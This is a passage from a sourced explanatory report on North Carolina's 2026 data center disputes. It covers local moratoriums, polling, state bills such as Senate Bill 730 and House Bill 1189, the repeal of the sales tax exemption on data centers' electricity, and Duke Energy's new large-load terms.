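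Large crowds and an unfavorable planning board recommendation preceded both county votes, so neither explains why the results differed. Money may explain more of the difference. Drox's estimate was less than $8 million a year for a county several times the size of Stokes, while Project Delta promised Stokes $20 million to $40 million.

### What opponents feared and what developers answered

Most of the arguments in the table come from Stokes County, where both sides had months to develop them. The complaint about secrecy comes from Lee County.

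| Concern | What opponents said | What developers said |
|---|---|---|
| Electric bills | Data centers are one reason bills are rising at twice the rate of inflation nationally, and a 2025 state law makes households pay an unfair share of fuel costs | On-site generators would power Project Delta until it could connect to the grid |
| Water | Even a closed-loop system eventually produces contaminated wastewater, which trucks might have to haul away | The project would recycle its cooling water and take none from the Dan River |
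| Noise | "How pleasant would this meeting be with a vacuum cleaner running day and night?" | No more than 70 decibels at Project Delta and less than 60 in Rural Hall |
| Land | "Once farmland is gone it's gone", and the Stokes site includes Native American burial grounds | No building on 900 acres of floodplain near the Dan River |
| Jobs | Construction jobs are temporary, and few people work in a finished data center | 250 to 500 well-paying jobs |
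| Secrecy | Residents heard about a "business park" and got a data center | Trustwell described light manufacturing and logistics; PointOne later filed the data center plan |

The developer's answer on electricity leaves the effect on bills to be settled later, and generators also pollute the air. Opponents had a weaker case on water. The developer estimated that the site would use 50,000 to 100,000 gallons a day, according to a flyer from Clean Water for North Carolina. That is about as much as 170 to 330 homes use, by the measure WFAE used in Charlotte. It could still be too much for Walnut Cove's wastewater system, but it is far below the summer peak at Charlotte's University Place site.

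The noise complaint was stronger. The flyer lists an open field at about 30 decibels, and most people would hear 70 as roughly 16 times as loud. Nations compared 70 decibels to a dishwasher. The US Environmental Protection Agency considers a daily average of 70 decibels safe for hearing, but noise at that level can still keep people awake.

These concerns crossed party lines. The Charlotte socialists who knocked on doors wanted much the same thing as many Republican primary voters in Stokes County. Cindi Olofsson, a Stokes resident, told commissioners that on almost any other issue the people in the room would spend the evening "passionately disagreeing with each other".

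Supporters were fewer at most hearings, and they often gave practical reasons. Union electricians in Canton and Charlotte spoke about steady work, and the head of Chatham County's economic development corporation spoke about the county's heavy dependence on residential property taxes. In Stokes County, resident Gary Wilkins said he loved how rural the county was but it could not keep paying its bills at the current rate. "Yes to data centers" signs began to appear there beside the "no" signs. Landowners also had a financial stake, since rezoning can make farmland much more valuable.

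Two Republican state representatives, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, wrote in April that residents' questions about energy, water, noise and who benefits deserved answers, but they opposed moratoriums because they thought the buildings, jobs and tax revenue would go elsewhere. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Carolina Public Press that data centers had produced more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in 2024. A county cannot tell from that statewide total what one project would pay after any tax breaks.

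### What the polls found

In March 2026, the Elon University Poll (2026) found that 44 percent of North Carolina residents would oppose "the construction of a large data center in their local community", 24 percent would support it, and 32 percent were unsure. Polls are better evidence than crowds of how many people are opposed, though crowds do show how strongly some people feel.

By late July, opposition had risen to 53 percent and support had fallen to 20 percent, with 27 percent unsure, according to Elon University's *Cooper continues to lead in North Carolina U.S. Senate race* (2026). YouGov interviewed people online from July 23 to 31 for a final sample of 800 adults. Elon University's *North Carolinians are defined more by shared identities than political movements* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.24 percentage points. If the March sample was about as large, the nine-point rise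 in opposition since then is probably more than chance. Developers were running an extensive public relations campaign during the same period, according to Leslie's *Majority of NC voters oppose data centers, aren’t worried about voter fraud* (2026). Poll director Jason Husser said the growing opposition spanned the political spectrum, CityView reported.

The October SurveyUSA poll found an almost even split, but it counted as supporters people who would allow data centers only if the companies paid their full costs. Elon asked respondents about data centers in their own communities and offered no such condition. Many people could accept data centers somewhere in the state on those terms and still oppose one nearby.

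A Carolina Journal poll earlier in the year found that more than 78 percent of likely voters wanted data centers to generate their own power and about 10 percent were opposed, according to WSOC-TV's *NC voters want data centers to generate their own power*. The result doesn't show what kind of power generation people would accept next door. Project Delta at first planned to generate its own power, and its generators became one of the main complaints against it.

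### From county boards to the governor

Winning a moratorium in one county did not stop data centers in the next. In June, Rania Masri, co-director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, defended the local moratoriums as proof that data centers were not "inevitable". That month, NC WARN, a climate group that has long campaigned against Duke Energy's use of fossil fuels, began asking Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium.

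In October, Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, the Carolina Federation and No Data Center Rural Hall demanded that state lawmakers halt hyperscale data centers for two years (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*). The Rural Hall group had already won its own fight in July. House Bill 1189, which would have paused data centers of 100 MW or more for two years, had failed to advance that summer.

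The Haw River Assembly organized an October 28 press conference in Pittsboro, where speakers appealed to the governor. The speakers included Haw Riverkeeper Emily Sutton and Crystal Cavalier-Keck, a member of the Occaneechi Band of the Saponi Nation. Cavalier-Keck directs 7 Directions of Service, one of the groups that sued Stokes County.

Taylor reported that organizers called Chatham the sixth county to demand a statewide moratorium, after Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham and Buncombe. The organizers were probably counting events held by activists, not decisions by county governments. Forsyth's commissioners had refused even a 180-day local pause about four weeks earlier, and Richmond County had used incentives to attract Amazon.

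NC WARN began to target Governor Stein more directly. On October 1 it demanded that the governor's office and the Commerce Department release records about their help in recruiting data centers, and later that month it started a statewide petition. On November 10 it announced a 30-second video ad featuring Stein's 2025 remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's Richmond County project. In *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development*, Heilman (2026) accused the governor of fueling a "data center frenzy" and called for a two-year freeze. The remark shows that Stein welcomed one project, but the records would be much better evidence of how much the state had helped recruit others.

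## What the legislature and the governor did

Opponents of data centers asked the legislature and Governor Josh Stein for a statewide freeze, but neither had imposed one by early December 2026. Lawmakers had ended one tax break. The House had passed a bill to regulate the largest data centers, but the Senate had not voted on it, and a bill for a two-year pause had never left its first committee.

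### What Senate Bill 730 would require

Senate Bill 730 began in March 2025 as a proposal to count existing nuclear plants and large hydroelectric dams toward the state's clean energy standard, according to the UNC School of Government's *Expand CEPS/Nuclear and Hydro* (2025). In May 2026, Republican representatives Matthew Winslow, Dean Arp and Kyle Hall proposed replacing its text with rules for data centers and utilities, Carolina Journal reported. The Senate had already passed the original bill, so the new text needed only a House vote and the Senate's agreement.

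The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), in the version the House passed on June 3, applies to data centers with a peak monthly demand of 100 MW or more. Of the four projects in Charlotte's pipeline, it would cover the two hyperscale campuses. It would not cover PointOne's 90 MW project in Lee County. Connected buildings on a campus count together, so a developer could not easily avoid the rules by splitting up a project.

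The definition of a data center excludes computers that only support another kind of business. Large manufacturers had worried that adding new technology could make a factory count as a data center, according to WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026). The House added the exclusion a day after the manufacturers' lobbyist raised the concern in committee.

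Before a local government approves a rezoning, special use permit or building permit, it must require a study of the data center's sound at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. It may also require studies of water, air quality, heat, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. Randolph County measures its 1,000-foot distance from the outdoor equipment, so on a large campus the state's study area could extend farther from the equipment than the county's.

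The bill sets no decibel limit. Local officials would compare the results with their own noise and zoning rules, so the results would be of little use in a county without such rules.

**Water.** The previous day's text, the fourth edition of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), required every covered data center to use closed-loop or liquid cooling. It also required an outside party to verify each year that the system still worked, with records of water losses and chemical treatment. A lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition objected, and the sponsors instead directed the state Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to write rules, according to WFAE's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026).

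Under the new wording, DEQ may require closed-loop or reclaimed-water systems where water supply is a concern. It may not allow systems that cool mainly by evaporation. The sponsors left in an older sentence that requires applicants to promise local officials a closed-loop or liquid cooling system. A developer might therefore have to promise a county a system that DEQ's rules did not require.

**Electricity contracts.** Each covered data center would need a contract with its utility that protects other customers from the cost of serving it. The contract would have to include a minimum bill, so a company that reserved 300 MW and used only 100 MW would still owe enough to cover what the utility had spent preparing to serve it. The contract would also have to last long enough to recover those costs and protect other customers if the company defaults or leaves early. WFAE reported a 15-year minimum,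 but the text the House passed doesn't specify a number of years.

Utilities would file the contracts with the North Carolina Utilities Commission, which regulates electric rates. The Public Staff, the state agency that represents customers before the commission, could examine even the confidential parts. Utilities would also report how much power each data center had contracted for and how much it had used over the previous three years. Those figures would help regulators spot inflated forecasts before customers paid for unneeded power plants.

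The bill does not settle how much of a new power plant counts as a cost of serving one data center. It allows but does not require the commission to write rules on contracts.

**Land, ownership and incentives.** Governments could not use eminent domain to acquire a data center site. Most buyers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia could not acquire a large data center or its land. Counties and cities could no longer offer incentives to attract one, but agreements they had already signed would stand.

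The incentive ban is the bill's clearest limit on local power. The section on sound and site studies states that it does not "prohibit, limit, or otherwise supersede existing local zoning authority", and no other part of the bill would end a local moratorium. But the 2024 limit on down-zoning had already reduced that existing authority. Charlotte still could not remove data centers from the eight districts that allow them by right, and a worrying sound study would not by itself give the city grounds to refuse a project that met its written standards.

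### Why the bill stalled

The bill's power plant provisions divided the House more than its data center rules did. They would bar regulators from letting Duke Energy retire coal plants or most gas plants until the regulators had approved construction of a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. Duke planned to begin retiring its remaining coal units in 2031 and finish in 2040.

It is uncertain how much the condition would delay those retirements. Skibell (2026) reported in *North Carolina Legislature tests governor with data center bill* that Duke hoped to win approval for some nuclear facilities as early as 2028. If one was large enough and stayed on schedule, the condition might not delay any retirements. Opponents worried that the schedule would slip and customers would pay to run old coal plants in the meantime.

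Many Democrats wanted to vote for the data center rules and against the rest of the bill. Representative Maria Cervania moved to split the bill, but the motion failed 49–63. The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #684* (2026) shows three Republicans joining the Democrats in voting for the motion and one Democrat, Shelly Willingham, voting against it. The House then passed the whole bill 69–44.

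Willingham and Pricey Harrison were the only Democrats who voted for it. Harrison had earlier objected to a study of the state's 2050 carbon neutrality goal because a legislative administrator would choose the researchers. She preferred the North Carolina Collaboratory, a state-funded research organization at UNC Chapel Hill, and the final text gave the Collaboratory that job.

The Senate referred the bill to its Rules Committee on June 8, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. On the day of the House vote, Senate leader Phil Berger had told reporters that he was unfamiliar with the details and said, "We'll see what they send over and we'll take a look at it."

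Industry opposition is one plausible reason for the six months without a vote, which Berger's remark doesn't explain. The Data Center Coalition had objected to the incentive ban, the cooling mandate and the contract terms, and the House had softened only the cooling mandate. The nuclear condition gave utilities and environmental groups their own reasons to care about the outcome, although Duke took no public position.

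Some of the bill's deadlines have passed, including the September 1 deadline for DEQ's water rules. Kings Mountain and Randolph County, which were waiting for the bill, would have been better off planning for the Senate not to act.

### House Bill 1189's two-year pause

House Bill 1189 would have stopped state agencies and local governments from issuing any permit or approval "for the siting of" a data center designed to use 100 MW or more from August 1, 2026 to August 1, 2028. Its main sponsors were Republicans Donnie Loftis and Bill Ward and Democrat Pricey Harrison. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists 15 sponsors in all, 12 Democrats and three Republicans.

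The North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026) would have given the Collaboratory $200,000 during the pause to study data centers in North Carolina and other states. The Collaboratory would have worked with utility regulators on the electric grid and other customers' rates, and with DEQ on water supplies and wastewater. It would also have examined noise, air quality and property values within three miles of a data center. Its report would have been due on December 1, 2027, eight months before the pause was to end, leaving legislators time to act on the findings.

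The bill was much tougher than a local pause, at least for large projects. Its text has none of the exemptions that state law attaches to local pauses. A hyperscale campus that had zoning approval but still needed a state permit might have had to stop for two years. Its owner would probably have sued over vested rights, and both sides could have disputed the meaning of "siting", which the bill does not define. Local governments would still have regulated smaller data centers.

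The rest of the bill was about taxes. Data centers would have had to apply every year for a certificate to keep their sales tax exemptions, and to disclose their jobs, average wages, spending and local incentives. Existing data centers would also have had to report five years of past figures to the state. The Commerce Department would then have used the companies' own data to estimate the lost revenue.

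The House sent the bill to its Rules Committee on May 5, and the UNC School of Government's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026) records no later action. House leaders instead focused on Senate Bill 730, which would allow large data centers under new conditions.

### The sales tax on electricity

North Carolina created its sales tax exemptions for data centers in 2006, when it was trying to attract a young industry. To qualify, a data center had to invest at least $75 million over five years, pay above the county's average wage and offer health insurance. It then paid no sales tax on construction materials, cooling equipment, computers, software or electricity. Since a 2015 update, the Commerce Department has found 37 data centers eligible, according to WFAE's *NC legislative leaders say they support rolling back data center sales tax* (2026).

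Early in 2026, Stein asked the department what the exemptions cost. Analysts had to work from public information:

| What the estimate covers | Sales tax not collected |
|---|---|
| All exemptions for data centers at the time | $45 million to $57 million a year |
| Electricity alone | About $20 million a year |
| All exemptions, if companies build every planned project | Up to $450 million a year |
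| Construction of those planned projects | $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion in total |

The electricity figure comes from WFAE's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption* (2026). The last two figures are upper bounds in practice, because companies rarely build everything they announce.

Loftis, Ward and Harrison introduced another bill, *Protect Taxpayers and Consumers* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), to repeal all the exemptions. Berger favored a narrower change, arguing that data centers should pay sales tax on their power bills as households do. House Speaker Destin Hall, whose home county has a Google data center, doubted that the state still needed an incentive to attract more data centers. The final budget followed Berger's approach.

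Stein signed the budget on July 7. Data centers must pay a 7 percent tax on electricity for billing periods that start on or after August 6, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). They must also report the tax to the state every quarter. Carolina Journal reported expected revenue of $21.4 million for the General Fund in 2026–27.

Computers, software and other qualifying equipment remain exempt. The accounting firm Grant Thornton (2026) lists cooling systems, generators and network equipment as qualifying. Lawmakers ended roughly two-fifths of the annual tax break, by the Commerce Department's estimates.

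A 100 MW data center that ran constantly and paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would now owe about $3.7 million a year in sales tax on its electricity. At a similar tax rate, it would still save about $7 million on every $100 million of exempt equipment, and this saving recurs because servers need regular replacement. The repeal probably won't stop many projects, but unlike local moratoriums, it applies to data centers that were already running.

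For a county that is still writing its standards, the budget act's extension of permit choice to rezonings may matter more than the tax.

### From recruiting data centers to charging them

In 2025, Stein celebrated Amazon's $10 billion project in Richmond County. His later statements were mostly about who should pay for the electricity. In August 2025 he created an Energy Policy Task Force to recommend ways to meet rising demand while keeping power reliable, affordable and clean. In 2026 he called for ending the sales tax exemptions.

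Senate Bill 730 was awkward for the governor because it combined data center rules he broadly supported with the coal provision and the study of the climate goal. In May his spokesperson said he was reviewing the bill and that data centers "must pay their own way", but would not discuss the other two provisions. Because the Senate has not acted on the bill, he has not had to decide whether to sign it.

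On July 23, Duke signed a voluntary federal pledge not to shift data centers' costs onto households and small businesses. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *NC leaders push Duke Energy* that Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson wanted the promise in a "legally binding large-load tariff", a separate set of rates and terms for very large customers. A proposed settlement of one of Duke's rate cases would have the company join a fast-track process to develop such a tariff. The settlement would also raise residential rates by about 9.5 percent over two years, and Jackson refused to join it.

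A tariff would do much of what Senate Bill 730's contract rules were meant to do, and the Utilities Commission can approve one without waiting for the state Senate. A separate federal ratepayer bill also stalled in the US Senate after passing the House by a wide margin in September, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

In October, Duke announced a further agreement with technology companies on the costs of serving data centers. NC WARN, the climate group behind the petition for a freeze, objected that the agreement covered power lines and other grid equipment but not new power plants. The group also said developers would mostly provide guarantees, which Duke could collect only if the developers broke their contracts (Heilman (2026), in *Duke Energy’s Latest Lie*). The objection about power plants is serious because new plants are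 among the largest costs that data centers could impose on other customers.

Stein had not agreed to a freeze by November 10, when Heilman accused him of having only "retreated on publicly praising" data centers. News reports through November include no direct response from him to the request. His other actions suggest that he expects more data centers and wants them to pay more.

### Could Stein order a freeze?

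New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers by executive order on July 14. It lasts up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Her order has no legal force in North Carolina, where the governor's powers depend on that state's own constitution and statutes.

Stein appears to have no clear power to do the same. Counties and cities get their authority over land use from the General Assembly, and section 160D-107 gives them the power to pause development. The Utilities Commission makes its own decisions about rates and power plants. DEQ answers to the governor, but it must process permit applications under statutes he cannot suspend by executive order.

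Emergency powers would not help much either. A statewide state of emergency expires after 30 days unless the Council of State, a group of statewide elected officials, agrees to continue it. After 60 days, only the legislature can extend it, so a two-year freeze would need legislators' support. The emergency laws were also written for hurricanes and epidemics, and are poorly suited to a gradual rise in electricity demand.

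The petition, *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina*, also asks Stein to stop all state tax incentives. He cannot repeal the remaining sales tax exemptions himself, because they are set by statute. He could more easily tell the Commerce Department to stop recruiting data centers and to publish what it knows about proposed ones. Those steps would do much less than a moratorium, but they would address part of the complaint about secrecy.

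### The task force and the 2027 session

DEQ Secretary Reid Wilson and Representative Kyle Hall, who helped write Senate Bill 730, lead Stein's 30-member task force (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2026). Its interim report in February found that data centers made up about 80 percent of the new demand Duke expected (Zhu, 2026, *Data centers threaten energy affordability, NC task force says*).

The task force proposed special fees or rates for very large power users, according to WSOC-TV's *NC task force proposes safeguards*. It also wanted state budget officials to calculate the cost of tax breaks, and it wanted lawmakers and regulators to plan how to monitor data centers' water and energy use. But most of its recommendations were assignments for itself, Turner (2026) reported. Accounts of the report mention no moratorium. On July 9, members were still developing recommendations for their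 annual report, according to a meeting summary from the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force (2026).

A new General Assembly takes office in January 2027, and unfinished bills from the old one do not carry over. Unless the Senate acts before then, supporters of Senate Bill 730 will have to reintroduce it. Supporters of the two-year pause and of the bill to restore Charlotte's zoning powers will also have to reintroduce their bills. Senate Bill 730 would have required a study of electricity rates by May 2027, and House Bill 1189 would have required a broader study by December 2027. Neither bill passed, so legislators will begin the session with no law requiring either study.

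As of early December, there were no public reports of a special session on data centers or a bill to cancel local pauses. The legislature could pass such a bill because local governments have only the powers it gives them. It restricted local pauses on residential development in 2011 and could do the same for data centers by amending a few lines of the moratorium statute.

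## Whether local pauses affect the whole state

Legislators who want to curb local pauses would have a stronger case if the pauses also harmed places that hadn't adopted them. Carolina Journal set out the main arguments in August. Gary Salamido, head of the North Carolina Chamber, a business association, said pauses discourage investors. State Representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely had argued in April that other states or countries would get the data centers instead. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, the free-market think tank that publishes Carolina Journal, doubted that the pauses would have much practical effect, because few places have the electricity, water and land that a data center needs.

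### Where the known projects stand

At least 93 data centers operate in North Carolina, and companies announced more than 20 new projects between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to Carolina Public Press. The table sorts the best-documented projects by how a local pause affected them.

| Position | Project | Size | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn before a pause | New Hill Digital Campus, Apex | About 300 MW | Developer may return if the town allows data centers |
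| Withdrawn before a pause | Energy Storage Solutions, Edgecombe County | 300 MW | Developer dropped its offer for county land |
| Withdrawn before a pause | Mooresville proposal | Large | Town adopted its pause afterward |
| Exempt | Edged Energy, Rowan County | About 400 acres | Site work has begun |
| Exempt | PowerHouse, Digital Realty and Digital Uptown, Charlotte | 712–912 MW together | Approved or in permitting before the pause |
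| Probably exempt | Eco TIP West, Chatham County | 750 MW | Judge ruled for the company |
| Outside the pause | Two projects in Yadkinville | Not given | Yadkin County's pause doesn't cover the town |
| No known pause | Amazon, Richmond County | $10 billion | County offered incentives |
| No known pause | Google, Lenoir | $1 billion | Expansion of a 2007 data center |
| No known pause | Microsoft, Catawba and Person counties | Two data centers | In development |
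| No known pause | Flexential, Salisbury | Smaller than Edged's | City changed its rules in June |
| No known pause | Project Delta, Stokes County | 1,844 acres | County approved the rezoning in September |
| No known pause | PointOne, Lee County | 90 MW | Company filed a site plan in June |
| Held up | American Tower, Charlotte | 3 MW | Rezoning on hold |

The Charlotte and Chatham projects that avoided a pause would draw between 1,462 and 1,662 MW. American Tower's 3 MW site is the only project in the table that a pause is still clearly delaying.

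A list of announced projects leaves out companies that gave up before announcing anything. Kings Mountain received many inquiries before its pause, and the owner of Canton's paper mill site was talking to possible users. A pause could have ended some of those conversations without a public record.

The three withdrawals are also hard to attribute to the pauses, since each came before the local vote. Residents' opposition probably contributed to both the withdrawals and the pauses in Apex and Edgecombe County. A developer might also have withdrawn because it expected a pause, but both local governments could have stopped the projects without one.

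Rowan County's pause came too late to stop the project that prompted it. Edged Energy bought its land from a private seller in November 2025 and began work, Carolina Public Press reported. The county commissioners didn't vote on the pause until April 2026. According to the tracker *North Carolina Moratoria*, the hearing notice exempted seven parcels belonging to EDC Charlotte LLC, which appears to be Edged's local company. The tracker also cites a television report of site preparation on about 400 acres along Long Ferry Road, including a power substation.

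Rowan County avoided the kind of dispute over exemptions that Chatham County had with Eco TIP by listing the exempt parcels. But state law exempts projects with certain approvals or applications, not the land itself. If Edged later planned another building on one of the seven parcels, Rowan would have to decide whether the exemption covered it.

Salisbury, the seat of Rowan County, instead changed its development ordinance on June 2 at the request of Flexential's developer. The council's change lets companies apply to build data centers within limits on size, noise and water use. Anne Little, the city's community engagement director, said this was not an "open door" policy. Residents were already protesting both Rowan projects, so there is little reason to think the county's pause pushed Flexential into the city.

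Amazon announced its Richmond County campus in June 2025, six months before Gates County adopted its pause, and promised at least 500 jobs. Because of that timing, the decision is not evidence of how companies respond to pauses.

Google's expansion is somewhat better evidence because the company announced it in 2026, when pauses were spreading. But Google has run a data center in Lenoir since 2007, so it already has buildings, power lines and a relationship with local officials there. A newcomer choosing among unfamiliar counties might be more cautious.

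### Whether pauses discourage investors

Salamido argues that even a pause that stops no particular project can hurt the state's reputation, because companies see that local rules may change, and a patchwork of rules makes it harder to invest anywhere in the state. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," Salamido told Carolina Journal. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition similarly told Carolina Public Press that a pause signals that an area is "closed for business" to other kinds of development too.

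Neither of them named a company that had stayed away. The best available check is the number of large customers signing contracts with Duke Energy, measured in gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts:

- **November 2025:** Duke had signed 3 GW of new agreements with data centers so far that year, according to Utility Dive's *Expected Growth*.
- **2026:** Deals with Microsoft and Compass Datacenters for North Carolina campuses brought Duke's data center total to 4.5 GW, as Saul, Burger and Miller (2026), in *Microsoft's Data Center in North Carolina to Be Powered by Duke*, reported.
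- **November 5, 2026:** Signed agreements covered 7.8 GW of a 15.4 GW late-stage pipeline, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026).

The pipeline is very large. It equals more than a quarter of the 55.7 GW of generating capacity that Duke Energy (2026) owns.

These totals are a rough guide at best, because Duke's electric utilities serve parts of six states and the November 2026 figures include factories. Companies also negotiate for months before signing, so some of the 2026 contracts reflect choices they made before the pauses. Still, if the pauses had badly frightened investors, signed agreements probably would not have grown this much in a year.

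Penrod (2026) reports in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that Duke's total pipeline has barely changed since the first quarter of 2026. Existing prospects kept signing, but the company did not add enough new ones to increase the total. Local pauses may be part of the reason, as may a shortage of power to offer or North Carolina's decision to start taxing data centers' electricity in August. The total doesn't show how much each possible cause contributed. Broad rankings of states for business wouldn't either, because they combine taxes, workers, schools and many other factors.

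*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), which covers the whole country, gives some support to Salamido's point about the patchwork. It reports that differing local rules add time and expense to projects, and that companies have to lobby hundreds of local governments. These burdens are real, but a county that writes permanent standards instead of adopting a pause also adds to the patchwork.

Local officials answer that they can't offer predictability when their codes don't mention data centers. Boiling Spring Lakes, a coastal town in Brunswick County, adopted a one-year pause on June 8, though it had received no proposals. "It wasn't to say that we don't want data centers," town manager Gordon Hargrove told Carolina Public Press. He said the pause would give the town time to decide whether and how it wanted them, in a county where growth already strains water and sewer service.

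This seems to me the kind of predictability Salamido wants, if the town finishes the work.

Several developers in Fayetteville could have applied immediately in 2025 but chose to wait for the city's rules, so at least some companies prefer having written standards to filing quickly.

Charlotte's planners and builders disagreed less about the city's pause than the shouting at its hearings might suggest. Rob Nanfelt, the building trade group director who called the council "very anti-business", told Fahey that a task force on data center rules made "all kinds of sense". He objected to the pause itself and what might follow it. Liz Morrell, a policy researcher at the Charlotte Urban Institute, attributed the pause to specific worries about data centers rather than a general turn against development. Other pauses near Charlotte had nothing to do with data centers. Troutman, for example, had a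 30-month moratorium because it was short of wastewater capacity. Investors wary of moratoriums therefore already had reasons to hesitate before the data center pauses began.

Extensions are harder to defend as a way to make the rules predictable. Charlotte extended its moratorium from 150 days to 497, and Swain County extended its own from one year to 20 months. After a few more extensions like these, a company could reasonably stop trusting the end date in any moratorium ordinance.

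### Whether projects go elsewhere

"If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," Willis and McNeely wrote. The two legislators suggested Virginia, Georgia or overseas, and warned about Americans' data ending up in China. The warning about China is the weakest part of their argument, because a company that can't build in Apex has many other places to try in the United States, including the two states they named.

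The claim about other states is more plausible, but by early December no public reports had described a project leaving North Carolina because of a local pause. Moving to another state might not solve a developer's problem. Aton found that most states had at least one city or county that had taken steps to pause data centers, and New York had a statewide moratorium.

Moving to the next town or county would be easier. Sanders thought a pause in a suitable place might delay a project or push it into a neighboring jurisdiction. Yadkinville and Salisbury, which allow data centers inside counties with pauses, are the obvious places to look for such moves, but their known projects were already under way or under discussion when the counties voted. Better evidence would be a developer who dropped an option on land in a paused county and then filed plans nearby.

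The tax revenue a county would lose is also uncertain. If the industry's figure of $1.3 billion in state and local taxes for 2024 is right, the state's 93 or more data centers averaged about $14 million each. But a few very large campuses probably account for much of the total, and part of the money goes to the state, so the average is a poor forecast for any one county.

When Google chose Lenoir, in Caldwell County, for a data center in 2007, it planned to invest $600 million and create up to 210 jobs. Google's current local payroll and the property tax it pays after incentives would be more useful to other counties than those promises, but none of the people Carolina Journal quoted gave either figure. Amazon's promise in Richmond County works out to one job for every $20 million invested, compared with one for about every $2.9 million in Google's original plan. Taxes are therefore likely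 to matter more than permanent jobs for counties competing for data centers now.

### Power, transmission and water

Sanders's argument fits most of the places that adopted pauses. Watauga County's planning director and a technology professional in Chowan County both said that the local grid could not support a large data center. Hillsborough's mayor, Mark Bell, told Carolina Public Press that the town had "very constrained water and sewer capacity" and could not support a hyperscale data center. In places like these, the state loses little investment from a pause, but residents also gain little protection, because a large data center was unlikely to be built there anyway.

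The argument applies much less well to Charlotte and Chatham County, which both had enormous projects planned. Canton's mill site also already has much of what a data center needs. The number of pauses is therefore a poor measure of their effect on the state, because one at a suitable site could matter more than twenty in places with no prospect of a data center.

Most developers put electricity first. In 2024, Duke Energy's finance chief, Brian Savoy, told investors that data center companies wanted to be in the Carolinas because carbon-free nuclear plants supplied more than half of the power there, Utility Dive reported. Before a company can get power from Duke, engineers study whether the grid can serve the site reliably. The company then signs a long-term agreement that can require it to pay for its own connection, post financial security, accept termination charges and temporarily cut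 its use when power is short, according to tEDmag's *Duke Energy launches Customer Protection Plus framework*.

A one-year local pause might delay a project by several years if the developer loses its place in Duke's queue. Duke told Eco TIP that keeping its place required proof of zoning. If Duke applies that rule widely, a developer in a county with a pause could lose its place while waiting and have to start again behind other companies.

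Many projects have to wait for power even without a local pause. Duke expected to supply Eco TIP between 2028 and 2030, so a pause that ended in February 2027 might not have delayed the opening, provided the company kept its place in line for power.

New power plants will take longer still, and most local pauses are short by comparison. On November 16, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) approved a plan for Duke to pursue about 3,840 MW of new gas generation between 2030 and 2033. The plan also includes up to 2,300 MW of solar power, up to 2,700 MW of additional batteries and later retirement dates for some coal units. The commission extended spending on early nuclear development but has not approved a new nuclear plant.

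Some of the expected demand may never arrive. *Duke Energy to issue $10B in equity* (Penrod, 2026) reports that advocates in North Carolina accused Duke of exaggerating its growth projections to justify its spending. In September, regulators refused Duke's request for a gas turbine project because of its cost and uncertain need, and found that Duke had not established how much the project would serve data centers, according to *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost* (DiGangi, 2026).

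### Who pays for the new capacity

Sanders wanted policymakers to let large users "build, bring, or buy their own power" so that households would not bear the risk. Duke accepted nearly the same terms in July when it joined the federal pledge, which also covers power lines and other delivery equipment, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy* (2026). Turning that promise into rates was harder.

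Governor Stein complained in April that Duke was shifting costs from large industrial users to ordinary customers. Fortune (2026) reported that data centers accounted for only a fraction of the price increases, so a rising household bill alone is not good evidence that data centers are to blame. The larger risk is that Duke builds equipment for a customer that leaves or never arrives.

A July settlement in one of Duke's rate cases kept some of those costs out of current bills by removing three unnamed projects to connect large customers, worth $173.2 million, according to WSOC-TV. Duke can ask to recover the money in a future case, and the Public Staff can object. Port City Daily (2026) reported that Microsoft and a Meta subsidiary signed the settlement. For Duke Energy Progress, one of Duke's two utilities in the state, the Public Staff also recommended removing $85.9 million for dedicated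 facilities such as a substation, according to S&P Global (2026).

On November 16, the same day it approved the power plan, the commission set new terms for data centers. EconoTimes lists the main ones:

| Requirement | What it means for a data center |
|---|---|
| Special rate schedule | Applies to demand above 50 MW |
| Contract of at least 15 years | Applies to demand above 100 MW |
| Minimum billing demand of 75 percent | A company that reserves 300 MW pays demand charges on at least 225 MW, even if it uses only 100 MW |
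| Payments and security for the grid | The company contributes to facilities built for it and provides letters of credit for transmission upgrades |
| Security for stranded generation | The company may owe a payment when its contract ends, to help cover power plants that Duke no longer needs |

PointOne's 90 MW project would come under the special schedule but would not need a 15-year contract. A 40 MW building would not be covered by the schedule, although the Public Staff had defined a large load as 25 MW or more.

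The commission has not decided the most expensive questions, including how to assign some transmission costs and how to calculate the stranded-generation charge. Rawe's *Duke Energy’s N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase* reports that four advocacy groups welcomed the new data center rates but objected that the commission had in effect let a stakeholder process decide whether data centers would pay their fair share of grid and power plant costs. The commission also again postponed a rate that would let technology companies build their own renewable power, according to Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff*.

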